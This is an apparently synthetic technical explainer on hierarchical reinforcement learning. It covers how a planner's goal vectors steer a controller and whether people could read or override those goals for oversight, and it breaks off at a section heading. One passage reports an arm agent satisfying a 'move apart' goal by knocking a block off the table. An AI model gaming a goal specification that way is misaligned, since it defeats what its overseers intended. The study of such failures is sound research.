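# Agents split into a planner and a goal-following controller: can their goals be read and overridden?

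## Background: how a planner directs a controller with goal vectors

Some artificial agents split decisions between a slower part, the planner, which chooses what to aim for next, and a faster part, the controller, which chooses individual actions, such as the force at each joint of a robot's leg. The planner passes its choice to the controller as a goal vector, a list of continuous numbers, which the controller receives along with the agent's current observations. Many papers call the two parts manager and worker, or high-level and low-level policy.

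Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning split agents into a planner and a controller mainly so that the agents learn long tasks faster, and oversight is seldom their main concern. But the split also means that the planner passes the current goal to the controller at a point the designers know in advance. A person could read the goal there, or override it by replacing it with another.

### Policies, rewards and goals

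Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In most current systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the sum of future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward r that arrives k steps from now then contributes γᵏr to the sum, where γ is between 0 and 1.

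An ordinary policy serves one purpose, the one its training reward favoured. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so the same network can act differently in the same state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) attaches a yes-or-no test to every goal. For a robot arm that has to move a box, the test is whether the box lies within a small distance of the target position. The reward is −1 for every step on which the state fails the goal's test, and 0 once it passes. The goal space is the set of possible goals, together with what their numbers stand for. In these arm experiments it had three dimensions, the coordinates of the object, and left out the posture of the arm.

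The controller of a two-part agent is a goal-conditioned policy. The planner is also a policy, but its actions are goals and it acts less often. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), an overview of the field, compares this to a person moving muscles every few milliseconds while deciding what to eat for lunch on a much slower timescale. This split shortens the chain of decisions. If each goal lasts ten steps, the planner makes only 100 choices in an episode of 1,000 steps. However, a split that fits the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour.

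### One cycle, step by step

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the simplest version of this arrangement. Its method, HIRO, trained a simulated four-legged robot to get through mazes and push blocks aside. In HIRO, a goal is a change of state. Here s is the current state, g is the goal and s′ is the next state. One cycle runs as follows.

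1. The planner observes s and outputs g. The target is the state s + g.
2. The controller takes s and g as inputs and outputs an action. The environment moves to s′.
3. The controller receives the reward −‖s + g − s′‖, where the double bars stand for straight-line length. This is the distance still separating the robot from its target, with a minus sign.
4. A fixed rule, with nothing learned in it, replaces the goal by what remains of it: s + g − s′.
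5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until c time steps have gone by. The planner then observes the new state and issues a fresh goal, whether or not the robot reached the old target.

Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022), in *SHIRO*, used the same two formulas with c = 10.

Suppose a robot is at position (2,1) on a flat floor. The planner issues the goal (3,0), which means moving three units along the first axis and none along the second, so the target is (5,1). The controller's first action moves the robot to (2.5,1). The remaining distance is 2.5, so the reward is −2.5, and the remaining goal is (2.5,0). If the next action moves the robot to (3.5,1), the reward is −1.5 and the remaining goal is (1.5,0). If the robot had instead drifted to (2.5,2) on its first move, it would have made the same forward progress but ended about 2.69 from the target, so the reward would have been about −2.69.

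The update in step 4 keeps the target fixed at (5,1), the sum of the robot's position and the remaining goal. Without the update, adding the vector (3,0) to the new position (2.5,1) would give (5.5,1), and the target would move away as fast as the robot approached it. Someone reading the goal also needs the robot's position, because (2.5,0) is a displacement and doesn't specify a location on its own.

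The formula above rewards the controller only for closing the distance to its goal, not for progress on the task. If (5,1) turns out to be a dead end, the controller still gets its full reward for going there. The planner is trained on the environment's own reward, summed over the c steps, so it gets less reward for choosing a dead end and has to learn to send the robot elsewhere.

### Learning from missed goals

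An untrained controller misses almost every goal. The distance reward still provides some information after a miss, because near misses score better than wide ones. A yes-or-no reward provides almost none, because every step scores −1 whatever the agent did.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate their remedy, hindsight relabelling, with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The same movement would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method stores each attempt with its original goal, then again with a goal the agent did reach, recalculating the rewards to match. Suppose the robot at (2,1) has the goal (3,0), which directs it to (5,1), but it ends up at (4,3) after ten steps. The method relabels this failed attempt with the goal (2,2), so the controller can train on the same ten actions as a success.

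The trick is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes, but not the effects of those actions. Those ten actions would have led from (2,1) to (4,3) under any goal. The trick requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which is one that can learn from behaviour other than that of its current policy.

A toy problem from the same paper shows most clearly how much relabelling helps. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Forty bits allow about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts with random flips will in practice never see a success. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved the problem only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but up to 50 with it. The technique also let Andrychowicz and colleagues train a simulated arm to push, slide and pick up objects from success-or-failure rewards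 alone, and the resulting policies worked on a physical robot. In those experiments relabelling did better with the yes-or-no reward than with graded ones, so rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal does not always train it better.

Hindsight relabelling is still in use. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compares a version close to the original with two variants that use the structure of the goals to choose which one to substitute.

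Relabelling also helps anyone trying to read the goals, because it trains the controller on (2,2) with examples in which the robot did move by (2,2). This links the goal's numbers to outcomes, but only for goals similar to those the robot has reached, since other goals get no such examples.

### Where the design comes from

The hierarchy of planner and controller dates back to 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for every region. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region. These commands came from a short, fixed list and were not yet vectors of continuous numbers, but two rules from that system still influence the field.

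Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards its subordinate for carrying out a command even if the command was a mistake, and gives no reward for disobedience, even if it helped. Dead ends work the same way in the robot example. Under "information hiding", each level sees only the detail it needs for its own choices, and a subordinate does not know what orders its manager received. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system learned more slowly than an ordinary learner at first but later overtook it. It also learned to carry out moves that the current task did not require, such as crossing into a quarter of the maze far from the goal.

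Dayan and Hinton's view of what commands mean bears directly on inspection. Subordinates need not understand their commands at first, but after training, a command's meaning to a subordinate is its influence on the subordinate's choices. On this view, "go south" means south only because training has made it produce southward movement, and only to the extent that it does.

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) introduced continuous goal vectors learned by a deep network. The DeepMind system played Atari games and solved memory tasks in 3D mazes. Its goals are directions in an internal state space that the planner's network learns. The controller's reward measures how closely the internal state has moved in the directions set over the last few steps, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite one). The design also relaxed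 reward hiding by giving the controller the game's reward as well, which worked better than a strictly feudal version. Learned directions and the shared reward both helped performance, but they make the goals harder to rely on for oversight. People can't tell what a direction in a learned space means without further work, and the game's reward gives the controller an incentive to pursue the score directly.

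### Why a known place for the goal might help

An observer can learn little from the forces at a robot's joints, but can easily follow a sequence of goals such as "reach the stairs", then "descend to the first floor". Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could monitor and correct an agent at the level of these goals. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour people can interpret.

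Splitting an agent this way is appealing because when an agent is a single network, an investigator must infer its aims, if it has any, from internal activity. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. Training had always placed the cheese near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the network sometimes went to that corner and ignored the cheese. Partway through the network, 128 channels of activity each form a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large value often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot, but it could not send the agent everywhere, and editing all 11 channels helped only slightly more. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other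 parts of the network that the search had missed must also have directed the agent towards the cheese.

Other attempts to find goals inside agents have been less successful. *Searching for Goals*, an undated study of an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, trained linear probes (simple predictors) to detect the agent's likely goals from its network's activity. The probes scored well, but no better than probes given the raw game observation, and steering the agent with them failed. Transplanting a small share of the weights from retrained copies did change what the agent pursued, but each new pursuit required its own retrained copy.

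Goals have proved easier to read in language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that recover the goal's location and several planned moves from the activity of an agent in a grid world. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) identifies 122 attention heads in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the combined output of these 122 encodes the next subgoal, an intermediate goal such as checking a list for palindromes. Three tokens before the model began writing the relevant code, a readout from these heads matched what it went on to do more than 90% of the time. Transplanting the same signal into a program in another language usually triggered the same operation. When the researchers cut those 122 heads off from the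 task description, however, the model kept most of its performance, which fell sharply only when they cut off 250.

So goals inside a single network can sometimes be read and sometimes be replaced, but the search for them may miss some. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes aligning an AI system by finding its internal search process and its internal concept of what people want, then pointing the search process at that concept. The plan depends on both existing in a form that someone can locate. In a two-part agent, the first half of this work is already done, because the designers chose where the goal goes. Whether reading or replacing the goal achieves anything depends on three further conditions.

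To read a goal, a person has to know what the vector means. This is easy when the vector is (3,0) on a floor plan. For the four-legged robot of Nachum and colleagues, the numbers are positions for the body and limbs, which a program can draw. Goals in a learned space have to be translated into a form people can understand. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) does this by turning them into images.

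The controller's actions also have to depend on the vector. They may not, because the controller also observes its surroundings and may do well from those alone. If every training run in a corridor ended at the same door, the controller could learn to head for the door whatever goal the planner issued. To guard against this, Vezhnevets and colleagues passed the goal through a linear map with no constant term, so that the controller could not learn to replace the goal with a fixed value. They also took individual goals that the planner had issued in the submarine game Seaquest and held each one constant for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it surface for air. This is decent evidence that the goals influence the controller, though a controller can respond to a goal without carrying it out correctly.

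Finally, the vector has to cover the part of the behaviour that matters. The goal (3,0) specifies where the robot should end up, but not its route, its speed or what it knocks over on the way. In one of Nachum and colleagues' tasks, the robot must push a block aside to reach its target, but the goals describe only the robot's own pose. An observer who read them perfectly would know where the robot was meant to go but might not predict that the block would move. Likewise, a person who replaces the planner's goal with (3,0) chooses where the robot should end up, but the controller's training determines how it gets there.

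## Choosing what the numbers in a goal vector stand for

The goal (3,0) from the robot example is easy to read on a floor plan, but designers can also make each number the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a gripper is holding the red block, or let a network learn what the numbers stand for. The choice determines who can read the goals and which goals the planner can issue.

### Physical quantities

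An engineer with a list of the variables and their units can read positions, heights and joint angles directly, and most other people can understand them once a program has drawn them. Goals written this way cannot include anything missing from the list. The main difficulty is measurement. A simulator already has a robot's exact position, but a robot in a real building needs a positioning system.

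Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran HIRO's published code with and without access to a simulated robot's true (x, y) position. In their task, Ant Gather, the four-legged robot gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each bomb it touches. It senses its joints and receives twenty range readings, ten for apples and ten for bombs, each giving the distance to the nearest object within a 36-degree slice. They found that the position was critical to HIRO's success.

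Their explanation is that with x and y available, the planner can set a change of position as a goal, which is useful for reaching an apple. Without them, a goal can only specify the remaining values, such as joint angles, which a robot can match anywhere on the floor.

Li and colleagues' own system, HiPPO, worked without the position. Its planner picks one of six numbered skills and its controller trains on the task's reward, so it doesn't need to measure the distance to a goal. HiPPO averaged between 3.2 and 3.8 points per episode from the raw readings, so they held enough information for the task. HiPPO also uses a different learning algorithm, and removing the position from HIRO took away an observation as well as a way of stating goals, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Still, it is good evidence that HIRO needs a goal space suited to the task. HiPPO doesn't need one, but its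 planner's choices are hard to interpret, because "skill 4" means nothing to someone who hasn't watched that skill in action.

### Goals that specify too much

Adding more physical quantities to the goal creates the opposite difficulty. HIRO's goals cover every positional reading, including those for the legs, because Nachum and colleagues wanted to avoid designing a goal space by hand for each task. To send the robot across the floor, the planner must also specify a pose for its legs on arrival, even though that pose doesn't matter to the task.

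The controller's reward depends on pose as well as position. If a robot with eight joints reaches exactly the right spot but each joint is half a radian from its target angle, the distance in the reward formula is √(8 × 0.5²), or about 1.41. The robot would get the same penalty for stopping 1.41 units short of the spot in a perfect pose. If the designers had used degrees instead of radians, the pose error would be about 81, and position would barely affect the reward.

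The problem is worse with camera images, because a full-state goal is then a whole target image, including shadows and background. Even without images, irrelevant detail makes the planner's job harder. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) trained planners and controllers on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks in which agents learn from a fixed dataset. On one task with three cubes, agents succeeded 23% of the time when the planner had to output complete states, compared with 41% when it output a compact learned code. Because a complete state contains everything the controller could need, the researchers attributed the lower success rate to the planner having to predict irrelevant details.

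One remedy is a mask, a list m of ones and zeros that marks which entries count. The reward becomes −‖m ⊙ (s + g − s′)‖, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With a mask that keeps only x and y, the robot earns full reward at the right spot in any pose. HIRO in effect already applies a mask, because its reward uses only the position observations. Someone has to choose the mask, which is simple for coordinates but doesn't work for images, because no fixed group of pixels corresponds to the robot's position.

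Another remedy is to make the goal a set of states and count reaching any of them as success. Andrychowicz and colleagues do this by accepting any box position within a small distance of the target. Masks and sets both leave the excluded details to the controller, which helps only if those details are unimportant.

### Yes-or-no predicates

A predicate is a statement about objects that is either true or false, and a list of predicates encoded as ones and zeros can serve as a goal vector. In *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) built goals for a simulated robot arm from four predicates: *close*, *above*, *in-bin* and *holding*. If we leave out the bin, the vector for a scene with a red and a green block has five entries: whether the blocks are close, whether red is above green, whether green is above red, whether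 the gripper holds red, and whether it holds green. Thousands of exact arrangements satisfy the goal (1,0,0,0,0), which specifies that the blocks are close together, neither is on top of the other, and the gripper is empty.

The planner in this system is a STRIPS planner, a type of search program from 1971, not a neural network. It takes the predicates that hold now, the predicates that should hold at the end, and a list of available moves such as "pick X" and "put X in bin". It then searches for a sequence of moves that leads from the current predicates to the desired ones. For a desk with four blocks to clear away, the plan has eight moves. A translation module turns each move into a goal vector, and the controller pursues that goal for a fixed number of steps before it receives the next one.

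Prakash and colleagues trained the controller, a goal-conditioned policy, with hindsight relabelling. Its reward depends on whether the current predicates match the goal, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each task.

The system completed between 90% and 100% of trials on each of eight tasks, including swapping two stacked blocks and clearing the desk. Two comparison agents had no planner. The one given its final goal as predicates completed 80% of trials when it had to move two blocks apart, but no more than 30% on any other task. The one given target coordinates for the blocks never exceeded 10% on any task. These results show how much the planner helped, but they are weaker evidence for predicates as a goal space, because no comparison agent combined a planner with coordinates.

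In one failure, the agent with predicates but no planner was given the task of moving two blocks apart and learned to knock one off the table. This satisfied the goal because the blocks were no longer close. Predicates cannot express gentleness, or a preference for keeping blocks on the table, unless someone thinks to add a predicate for it.

Anyone who knows the vocabulary can read these goals. Prakash and colleagues argue that a person could also inspect the plan, add subgoals or change their order, but they did not test this with people. But someone has to choose the predicates in advance and write a program that computes them. This was easy in a simulator that provides the position of every block. The researchers suggest that a network could learn to compute the predicates from camera images, using a few labelled examples.

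The vector also grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten blocks need 45 entries for *close*, 90 for *above* and 10 for *holding*. Prakash and colleagues dropped *above* to simplify the problem, even though they used only three blocks.

### Features learned from data

Learned features are attractive when designers cannot list or measure the right variables, but early results were poor. In the original HIRO experiments, Nachum and colleagues replaced positional goals with features learned from the task's reward, following the approach of Vezhnevets and colleagues. The success rate in the maze fell from 99% to zero, and the average score on Ant Gather fell from 3.02 to 0.03. The test reimplemented only one component of Vezhnevets and colleagues' system inside HIRO, so it does not show that their original system was poor. Nachum and colleagues attribute the difference to positional goals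 letting the controller collect useful rewards from the first step, before the planner has learned anything.

In *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) then studied how much performance an agent can lose by using a learned goal space. A function f maps each state s to a short vector. A goal is a point in the space of these vectors, and the controller tries to bring f(s) close to it. If f discards information about the state, there may be some useful behaviour that the planner cannot select with any goal. The researchers define the loss as the largest performance gap, over all starting states, between the best agent whose planner can select any behaviour directly and the best agent whose planner has to go through goals.

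Their simplest theorem covers a planner that issues a goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action, some goal would make the controller produce nearly the same next state, with the probability of any outcome differing by at most ε. The loss is then at most

2γR·ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. So a goal space can throw away a great deal of information safely, provided the planner can still bring about every *effect* that an action could have. The guarantee is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is 19,800ε. No two agents can differ by more than 200 under those settings, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01.

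The theory leads to a training method in which a second network takes the current state and the next few actions and predicts where f will place the resulting states. Training pulls the prediction towards the features of the states that did follow and away from the features of states drawn at random from past experience. This optimizes f on average over states the agent has visited, whereas the theorem requires a small error everywhere.

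The learned features resembled coordinates. As a four-legged robot walked through a U-shaped corridor, its two learned numbers traced nearly the same path as its true x and y. This held even when the researchers replaced the coordinates in the robot's observations with a 5-by-5-pixel image from above. On all but the simplest tasks, these features were the only learned goal space that performed nearly as well as true coordinates.

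But the resemblance depends on the task. When the robot had to push a small block through the corridor, Nachum and colleagues changed either the robot's or the block's coordinates in the observations and measured how far the features moved. Changing the block's coordinates moved them much more. A person who assumed that the two numbers gave the robot's location would have misread them. The researchers describe a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior", which is close to Dayan and Hinton's view that a command means whatever it makes the subordinate do.

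Reading learned features takes extra work, such as plotting them against known quantities or training a decoder. Learning them takes data and computing power but no hand-written list of variables. What they leave out depends on the agent's experience. For example, in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) gave the controller a direction and a distance in a learned space instead of the target's raw coordinates. This helped on most of nine tasks, but on one where a four-legged robot has to move a ball to a target, the new controller reached the target in about 12% of trials, compared with 24% for one given raw coordinates. Early in training the robot rarely moved the ball, so there was little data for learning features that distinguish the ball's position from the robot's.

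### When nearby points are far apart

Distance-based rewards rely on the assumption that the goal is easy to reach from any state close to it. A wall can break this assumption. For example, a grid has two rows of squares, with columns 0 to 7, and a wall between the rows with a single opening at column 7. The robot stands at column 2 of row 1, or (2,1), and moves one square per step. The planner sets the target (2,2), directly across the wall. The straight-line distance is 1, but the shortest route takes 11 steps: five to the opening, one through it and five back.

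If the planner issues a new goal every ten steps, the distance reward teaches the controller to wait at the wall instead of taking the correct route. Waiting earns −1 per step, or −10 in total. The first ten steps of the correct route earn about −31, because the robot has to move away from the target before it can approach, and it still hasn't arrived after those ten steps. The planner can learn to avoid such targets, as it does with dead ends, but a person who read the goal as "one square away" would expect the robot to be almost there.

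Learned features can have the same fault. If a network places states near each other because their images look alike, it may put the two sides of a plain wall close together. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, but travel often takes longer one way than the other. For example, a robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need fifty to climb back.

Features learned from the order of events do better. Swaminathan and colleagues used a network that places a state and action near the states that tend to follow them. When they plotted the learned distance to a goal across a maze, the lines of equal distance bent around the walls.

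### Describing a goal by how long it takes to reach

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, take this idea to its conclusion. They describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state, which in a predictable environment is the smallest number of steps needed to get there. With states s₁ to s_K, the goal's code is

φ(g) = [d(s₁,g), d(s₂,g), …, d(s_K,g)].

Three reference points are enough to show how this works in the two rows of squares: the left end of row 1, the left end of row 2, and the square in row 1 beside the opening. The robot's square (2,1) has the code (2,13,5), and the square across the wall has the code (13,2,6), so their codes are far apart even though the squares touch on the floor plan. The square (6,1), four units away on the robot's own side, has the code (6,9,1), which is much closer to the robot's.

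Park and colleagues prove that the full list contains enough information to choose the best action in every state. They also prove that it leaves out irrelevant detail, so two observations of the same underlying situation, such as two photographs that differ only in background noise, get the same code. That would solve the problem of over-specified goals without a hand-made mask.

Nobody can compute the full list for a realistic robot, so the practical version approximates it. One network turns a state into a short vector, another does the same for a goal, and training makes the product of the two vectors predict a transformed distance. The goal's vector then serves as the code. An engineer could read the exact list because each entry is a number of steps from a known place, but the individual entries of the learned vector have no such meaning.

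The experiments used single policies whose goals came from the benchmark instead of a learned planner. With one standard learning algorithm, average success across 13 OGBench tasks with non-image observations was 41% with the learned codes, compared with 34% with raw goals. The best of four other learned codes averaged 35%. Gains were largest in manipulation, with success on a two-cube task rising from 35% to 60%. However, success on a ball-dribbling task fell from 47% to 31%.

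On two puzzles with camera images, agents given the codes scored zero, while agents given raw goal images scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues traced this failure to the network's layout. A network that encodes the goal separately cannot compare the current and target images pixel by pixel from the start. When they forced an agent with raw goals to process the two images separately, its score also dropped to zero.

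Travel time can also divide the state space into regions, which makes each goal a set of states. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023) requires that for any two regions G and G′, a controller that aims for G′ for k steps ends up inside G′ from every starting state in G or from none. Suppose one region contains both (2,1) and (2,2), the target region is the left end of row 2, and k is 2. The robot reaches the target from (2,2) but not from (2,1), so the region breaks the rule. Splitting it separates the two sides of the wall.

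In *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation*, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2024) combined such regions with planning at several timescales in a three-layer method called STAR. They designed it for tasks in which the outcome of a goal depends on many variables, where they found that earlier learned goal spaces did not scale. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes guarantees that STAR's regions settle after a finite number of splits and that the gap in performance between its final policy and the best one is bounded.

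A short list of regions is easier to inspect than a continuous learned space, at least when the underlying state consists of physical quantities that a program can plot. The planner cannot choose between states inside one region, so its goals may omit differences that matter to people but don't affect reachability.

### What the 2026 experiments changed

Much of this work assumed that a code good for predicting distance would also be good for control. *HIQL* (2023), an influential planner-and-controller method for fixed datasets, takes its goal code from an intermediate layer of the network that predicts distance. The paper includes a proof that such a code is enough for choosing actions. Hyeon and colleagues point out that the proof covers only codes that depend on the goal alone, but in practice HIQL's code also depends on the current state.

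Even on a number line, a goal's distance from the agent doesn't determine which action the agent should take. If the agent is at 5 and can move one step left or right, goals at 4 and 6 are both one step away. A goal vector that records only this distance is the same for both, although they need opposite actions. Recording each goal's distance from every state would distinguish them.

Hyeon and colleagues call a code action-sufficient if, once the controller knows the state and the code, the full goal adds no information about the best action. In symbols, I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where I is mutual information, A the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the code. They show that this mutual information also sets a lower limit on the controller's error, however much data or training the controller gets.

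When controllers were given perfect subgoals in cube tasks, to rule out planning errors, those whose goal code came from distance prediction still did much worse than those whose goal code was trained together with the controller. In full planner-and-controller agents, the jointly trained code raised success from 1% to 28% on a four-cube task and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images.

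Goal vectors that improve control may be harder for people to read. In a small grid world where Hyeon and colleagues could compute everything exactly, a code that kept only the direction to the goal, not the distance, tended to succeed. The direction is enough for the controller to choose its next move, but a person reading the code could not tell where the agent was meant to stop.

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, questioned whether the structure of the code matters. They computed exact shortest-path distances in OGBench mazes and used them in place of Park and colleagues' learned codes. In a large maze, agents succeeded 30% of the time with exact codes and 32% with learned ones. The researchers then corrupted the exact codes until distant goals appeared in roughly reverse order, which made no statistically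 detectable difference. When they instead gave each maze cell a list of random numbers as its code, success was again 32%.

However, attaching the same random numbers to the robot's *own* position raised the success rate by almost 40 percentage points. These agents had been struggling to tell where they were, and used the goal code mostly as a label for the destination. The tests covered mazes with known coordinates, so they don't show whether the structure of the code explains the gains Park and colleagues saw in manipulation.

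Random codes can work here because the maze agents' reward depends only on whether they have reached the goal. HIRO calculates its reward from the goal's numbers, so scrambling those numbers would also scramble the reward. This would explain why HIRO depends so heavily on position data while the maze agents can use arbitrary labels. An agent's success is therefore not evidence that its goal space has a readable layout. A person could decode random labels with a lookup table, but could not read a vector missing from the table, even if it were close to a listed one.

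## How training the two parts together changes what a goal means

Nothing in the planner's training requires a goal to specify where the robot should end up, even when the goal is in metres and looks easy to read. HIRO's planner is trained on the environment's reward, so a vector that makes the controller do something useful gets the same reward whether or not it describes the result.

Suppose the task reward is highest when the robot ends up 4 metres ahead, and a half-trained controller covers 80% of any requested distance before the next goal arrives. A goal of 4 metres moves the robot only 3.2 metres, while a goal of 5 metres moves it 4. The planner therefore learns by trial and error to issue 5, and a person who reads that goal as the place where the robot will end up will be wrong by 1 metre.

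Meanwhile, the controller is rewarded for closing the remaining distance. Once it covers 100% of each request, the old goal of 5 metres moves the robot 5 metres. Someone reading the goal can now correctly predict where the robot will stop, but the robot overshoots the useful spot by 1 metre until the planner learns to request 4 metres. Only the controller's training pulls the goals towards their literal meaning, while the planner's training adapts to whatever the controller currently does.

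The planner's goals may be inaccurate even when the controller is perfect. If the robot can walk at most 4 metres in the time allowed, goals of 4, 6 and 10 metres straight ahead all produce the same movement, and the planner's reward gives it no reason to choose the accurate one. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for predictable environments. The first k steps of the shortest route to a distant goal are also the shortest route to the state the robot reaches after those k steps, so an optimal controller can take the same actions for either goal. A reader may therefore learn only the robot's direction from a distant goal.

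HIRO's goals do seem to work like this. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots them alongside the path of the simulated four-legged robot and reports that the planner had to set distant goals to guide the controller.

### Why old experience misleads the planner

HIRO's planner learns from a store of 200,000 past records. Each record contains a state, the goal the planner issued there, the task reward over the next ten steps and the state at the end of those steps. The store gains one record every ten steps, so the oldest can be two million steps old. The controller's network changes after every step.

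In the example, an old record might show that a goal of 5 metres moved the robot 4 metres and earned a high reward. The improved controller would move the robot 5 metres for the same goal, so a planner that trains on the old record will overvalue that goal. Researchers call this the non-stationarity problem, because the effect of the planner's choices keeps changing while it learns.

The problem is smaller when the controller changes slowly. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if an update changes the controller's action probabilities by at most ε, the probability of being in a given state after c steps changes by at most 2εc. With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.2. But the bound covers a single update, and small changes can add up over two million updates.

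### HIRO's correction

Nachum and colleagues correct each old record by finding a goal that would make the *current* controller repeat the recorded actions.

1. The method assembles ten candidate goals. One is the original goal, another is the change of state that actually occurred, and the other eight are random goals scattered around that change.
2. For each candidate, it feeds the recorded states to the current controller and computes the actions the controller would take, updating the remaining goal at each step as usual.
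3. It scores the candidate by −½ Σ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖², where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the current controller's action for the same state and the candidate goal. A score of zero is a perfect match.
4. The best candidate replaces the goal in the record. The states, actions and rewards stay the same.

In the example, the whole ten-step move counts as one action, measured by the distance covered. In the record, the goal is 5 and the move is 4, but the controller now covers 100% of each request. The original goal would now produce a move of 5, which differs from the recorded move by 1 and scores −0.5. A goal of 4, the actual displacement, would produce a move of 4 and score zero. The method changes the recorded goal to 4, so the planner can learn the new request without trying it.

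If the controller still covered only 80% of the requested distance, a goal of 5 would reproduce the recorded move and score zero, while a goal of 4 would produce a move of 3.2 and score −0.32. The method would keep the 5, and the reader would still be wrong by 1 metre. HIRO's correction keeps old records consistent with the current controller, but it doesn't ensure that a goal matches the move it produces.

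The correction is also approximate. At 90% coverage, the goal that matches the record is about 4.44, which is not one of the two fixed candidates. The method picks 4 unless one of the eight random goals is closer. With the spread HIRO uses for horizontal position, that happens a little under half the time in this one-dimensional case. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, also argue that errors in the predicted states accumulate over the course of the correction, and they use a learned model of the environment to reduce them.

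### How much the correction helps

The full HIRO system succeeded in 92% of trials on Ant Push, where the robot must move a block out of its way, and 66% on Ant Fall, where it must push a block into a chasm and walk across it. These scores come from the best policy found in ten million steps, averaged over ten training runs.

Nachum and colleagues also trained HIRO without the correction, and it still did fairly well, though the correction made a significant difference on the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall. They published this comparison as learning curves, without a table of final scores. HIRO probably did well without the correction because new records keep replacing old ones, and the effect of each goal becomes stable as the controller stops changing. But these results are little evidence of whether people could read the goals, because the planner in the example earns its full reward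 while issuing 5 to get 4.

The one tabulated variant of the correction replaces the search over candidates with a simpler rule, based on the system of Vezhnevets and colleagues. The rule rewrites each goal as the change that occurred plus a little noise, which assumes that the controller roughly does what its goals describe.

| Version of HIRO | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall | Ant Gather (points) |
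|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over ten candidates | 99% | 92% | 66% | 3.02 |
| Goal rewritten as the actual change | 0% | 56% | 1% | 0.41 |

Training the planner as though its goals were literal was therefore expensive in this system.

### Freezing the controller

The simplest way to stop a goal's meaning from changing is to stop training the controller. Nachum and colleagues trained the controller alone for two million steps on random goals, then froze it while the planner learned. This beat the full system on Ant Gather, the apple-collecting task, which suggests that the correction leaves some of the problem unsolved. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks. The researchers think this is because those tasks need different movements at different stages, and a frozen controller can't learn new ones when the robot reaches a new part of the environment.

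Freezing the controller keeps a goal's meaning constant, but the agent may still not do exactly what the goal specifies. If the controller is frozen when it covers only 80% of the distance it is given, a goal of 5 metres will always move the agent 4 metres. A person could measure that shortfall once and keep using the result, which isn't possible while the controller is still learning.

### Rewarding the controller only for reaching goals

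HIRO's reward rule gives the controller no direct incentive to ignore an unhelpful goal. The numbers in a goal therefore keep referring to the same target, although the controller may take a long time to reach it. Such a rule can also reduce performance, as it did in the strictly feudal version of Vezhnevets and colleagues' system.

Hindsight relabelling should tie the goals more closely to outcomes. When Nachum and colleagues added a form of it to HIRO's controller, learning sped up at first but soon levelled off. They suspect it levelled off because the controller had to learn to satisfy almost any conceivable goal, not just the ones the planner issued.

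### Penalising missed goals

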